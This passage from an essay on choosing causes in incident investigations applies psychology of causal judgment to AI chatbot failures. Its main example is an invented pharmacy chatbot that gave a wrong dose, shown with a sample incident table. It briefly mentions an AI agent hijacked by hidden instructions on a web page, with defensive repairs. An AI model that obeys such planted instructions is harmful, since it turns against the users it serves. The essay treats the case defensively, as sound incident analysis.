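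Dekker is right that a conjunctive failure has no single sufficient cause, but some of its conditions deserve more attention because they are much easier or more useful to change. Hitchcock and Knobe could use their argument to add that an abnormal condition is a sensible place to stop. Given Dekker's objection, investigators should still explain why they stopped where they did. Investigators who stop at the first familiar fault usually haven't made a conscious decision to stop there, whereas others can examine a stated reason such as "We stopped here because the pharmacy can change this."

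Deviations can also become so routine that nobody notices them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the booster rocket seals on earlier flights and had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. James Reason's *The Human Contribution* explains that routine violations are common where procedures are clumsy and the organisation rarely punishes a breach or rewards compliance. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people wear across a park's grass when the official paths do not take them where they want to go.

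An investigator who looks only for what was unusual will overlook a routine violation, especially a widespread one. A prescriptive norm would still let the investigator identify it, since a skipped review breaks the policy however often it happens. But managers may eventually change the policy to match the practice. Neither norm will then show anything wrong, so the investigator will need a standard from before the practice changed, such as the safety case for which the pharmacy first adopted reviews.

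Park managers can pave the muddy tracks Reason describes instead of fencing off the grass. Similarly, if engineers skip the review because it takes three days, shortening it to an hour may do more good than making the rule stricter.

### Whether selection belongs to conversation

The conversational explanation of selection is that people mention only the relevant cause. Bebb and Beebee illustrate it with a driver who needs petrol. If you tell the driver that there is a petrol station down the road, knowing that it is closed, what you say is true but misleading. "The assistant caused the problem" might likewise be true but misleading, because it suggests that the assistant did something wrong.

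Some evidence supports this. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted emails because two people had logged in, one of them against the rules. When participants were given the option of saying that the emails were deleted because both people had logged in, more than 90% chose it.

Other studies count against it. Clarke and colleagues (2015) described a collision between a driver who ran a red light and another driver, Greta, who broke no rule. They told some participants that many things had caused the collision, and even that it would not have happened if Greta had not driven into the intersection. These statements did not change the effect of the broken rule, although 38% of participants agreed at least slightly that Greta was a cause. In a very small study, Knobe and Fraser asked separately what a witness could appropriately mention and what the witness believed.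 Even when it was appropriate to mention the person who had followed the rules, participants thought the witness believed that the rule-breaker was the cause.

The question is still open, but Buckwalter's result is useful for designing incident forms whichever side is right. A form with one box for "root cause" forces investigators to choose a single condition, and the same investigators may answer differently if the form lets them list several.

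Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, accept Hitchcock and Knobe's psychology but regard the effect as a bias. On their view, as Bebb and Beebee explain it, people rely on whichever alternatives come to mind most easily, a shortcut that also causes errors when they estimate probabilities. If so, an investigator should correct for the effect.

In a version of the gardening story with insecticides, Samland and Waldmann told some participants what the two gardeners had sprayed. These participants rated the gardener who used the forbidden chemical as more of a cause. Other participants, who saw slides of what happened to plants with neither chemical, with each one alone and with both, rated the two gardeners about equally. Bebb and Beebee point out that one group must have been wrong, because both were judging the same situation.

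An investigator who reruns a chatbot with and without each condition is in a similar position to the people who saw the slides, and so may give less weight to the broken rule than someone who reads a narrative of the incident. But reruns may not remove the effect of rarity. In the experiments with balls and blockers, participants watched the events themselves and still favoured the unlikely event when the outcome needed both events.

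Even if choosing which cause to mention is a matter of conversation, it can be done well or badly. Harding and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a death on the road to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. They think that all four describe parts of one causal structure, and that the best part to mention depends on what the listener has to decide. They measure an explanation's quality by how much it improves the listener's decisions.

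An incident report has many readers with different decisions to make, so a single named cause cannot serve them all. The pharmacy has to choose a repair, a regulator may have to decide whether other pharmacies are at risk, and the customer may be considering a lawsuit. Harding and colleagues allow that a speaker may leave out a useful cause because a longer answer takes more effort, but adding a line to a written report takes almost none.

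### What readers infer from a named cause

When someone says that one thing caused another, people also infer things the speaker didn't state. Suppose a student who had to pass two exams to get into medical school says, "I got in because I passed anatomy." Most listeners will guess that anatomy was the exam the student expected to fail.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2021), in *Inference From Explanation*, tested such inferences with 154 people. Some saw balls that had to pass blockers, and others saw a version of the motion-detector story. Participants knew whether the outcome needed both events or only one, and learned which event an observer had given as the explanation. They then judged whether that event was normal or abnormal. On a scale where 50 meant unsure and 100 meant definitely abnormal, answers averaged 84.58 when the outcome needed both events and 41.42 when either was enough.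 It made no difference whether the abnormal event was unlikely or forbidden.

In a second experiment, participants who knew whether the named event was normal could infer how the events combined to produce the outcome. If the speaker named the abnormal event, participants tended to conclude that both events were necessary for the outcome.

Naming a cause can therefore inform people efficiently. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to infer the hidden rule of an urn game. Those who were told which draw someone had selected as the cause came closer to the rule than those who only saw the draws or who heard other kinds of causal explanation. Investigators usually have to establish the facts as well as choose what to mention. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports that 284 participants who had to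 infer unseen events from the evidence while selecting causes still showed the usual patterns of selection.

The same inferences can make a true company statement misleading. If a company announces that a failure happened "because of the user's prompt", readers who assume that the failure also required a flaw in the model will infer that the prompt was abnormal. They can't tell from the announcement whether the prompt was rare or against the rules, so they may mistake an unusual but innocent question for misuse.

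When a company names a rule violation, as xAI did with the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt, readers may conclude that following the rule would have prevented the harm, even though the company's statement does not establish this.

Listeners can rely on these inferences when the speaker knows the facts and wants to be helpful, and Kirfel and colleagues assume both in their account. A company facing a lawsuit may know the facts but has its own interests to protect, and it can choose the true statement with the most convenient implication. Regulators could limit this by requiring companies to state how common each condition was and which rule, if any, it broke, so that readers have less to guess.

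### What incident frameworks ask for

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three categories. System factors, such as training data, belong to the AI system itself. Contextual factors, such as the tools it can use or a web page with hidden instructions, belong to its surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles a task, such as misunderstanding a request. To identify these causes, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools.

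This framework guards against ending an investigation too early. Cognitive errors come closest in time to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues hold that they arise from the system and its context, so an investigator who has found one still has to explain it. The categories also lead to different repairs. For the agent that a web page hijacked, the repairs include blocking known malicious sites and filtering the input better. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and context can be hard to distinguish. They also apply the framework to hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident, so an organisation could use it on a routine violation before anyone gets hurt.

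The EU's AI Act requires less detail about causes. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The duty to report applies even if the system was only one of several causes, so a provider cannot avoid it by pointing to a more abnormal condition.

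Neither approach calls for investigators to record which norm a condition violated, so a report can use "abnormal", or a word like "misuse" or "anomalous", without saying what the writer compared the condition with. An investigator can prevent this by recording separately which conditions made a difference, which were abnormal and by what norm, and what to repair. Here is such an entry for the pharmacy, with invented figures. It names no single cause because each reader can select one from the facts it provides.

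| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The chatbot told a customer to take twice the right dose. |
| Conditions that made a difference | An edit to the system prompt and the customer's phrasing. With both, 191 of 200 reruns gave the wrong dose. Without the edit, none of 200 did. With ordinary phrasing, none of 200 did. |
| The edit | Forbidden but common. It broke the pharmacy's own change-review policy, which exists to catch dosage errors. Engineers skipped the review for 60 of the pharmacy's 100 edits in the past year. |
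| The phrasing | Permitted but uncommon. It appeared in 10% of the questions this chatbot received in the past year. Its frequency at other pharmacies is unknown. |
| Conditions left as normal | The model's weights, which had not changed since the last test; the temperature, which was at its default; and free-text input, which is part of the design. Investigators did not test other models. |
| Where the investigation stopped | At the software that accepts unreviewed edits, because the pharmacy can change it. Only the developer can examine the model's training. |
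| Repairs | Make the software reject unreviewed edits. Check every dose against the dosage table before the customer sees it, since other phrasings may expose the same weakness. |
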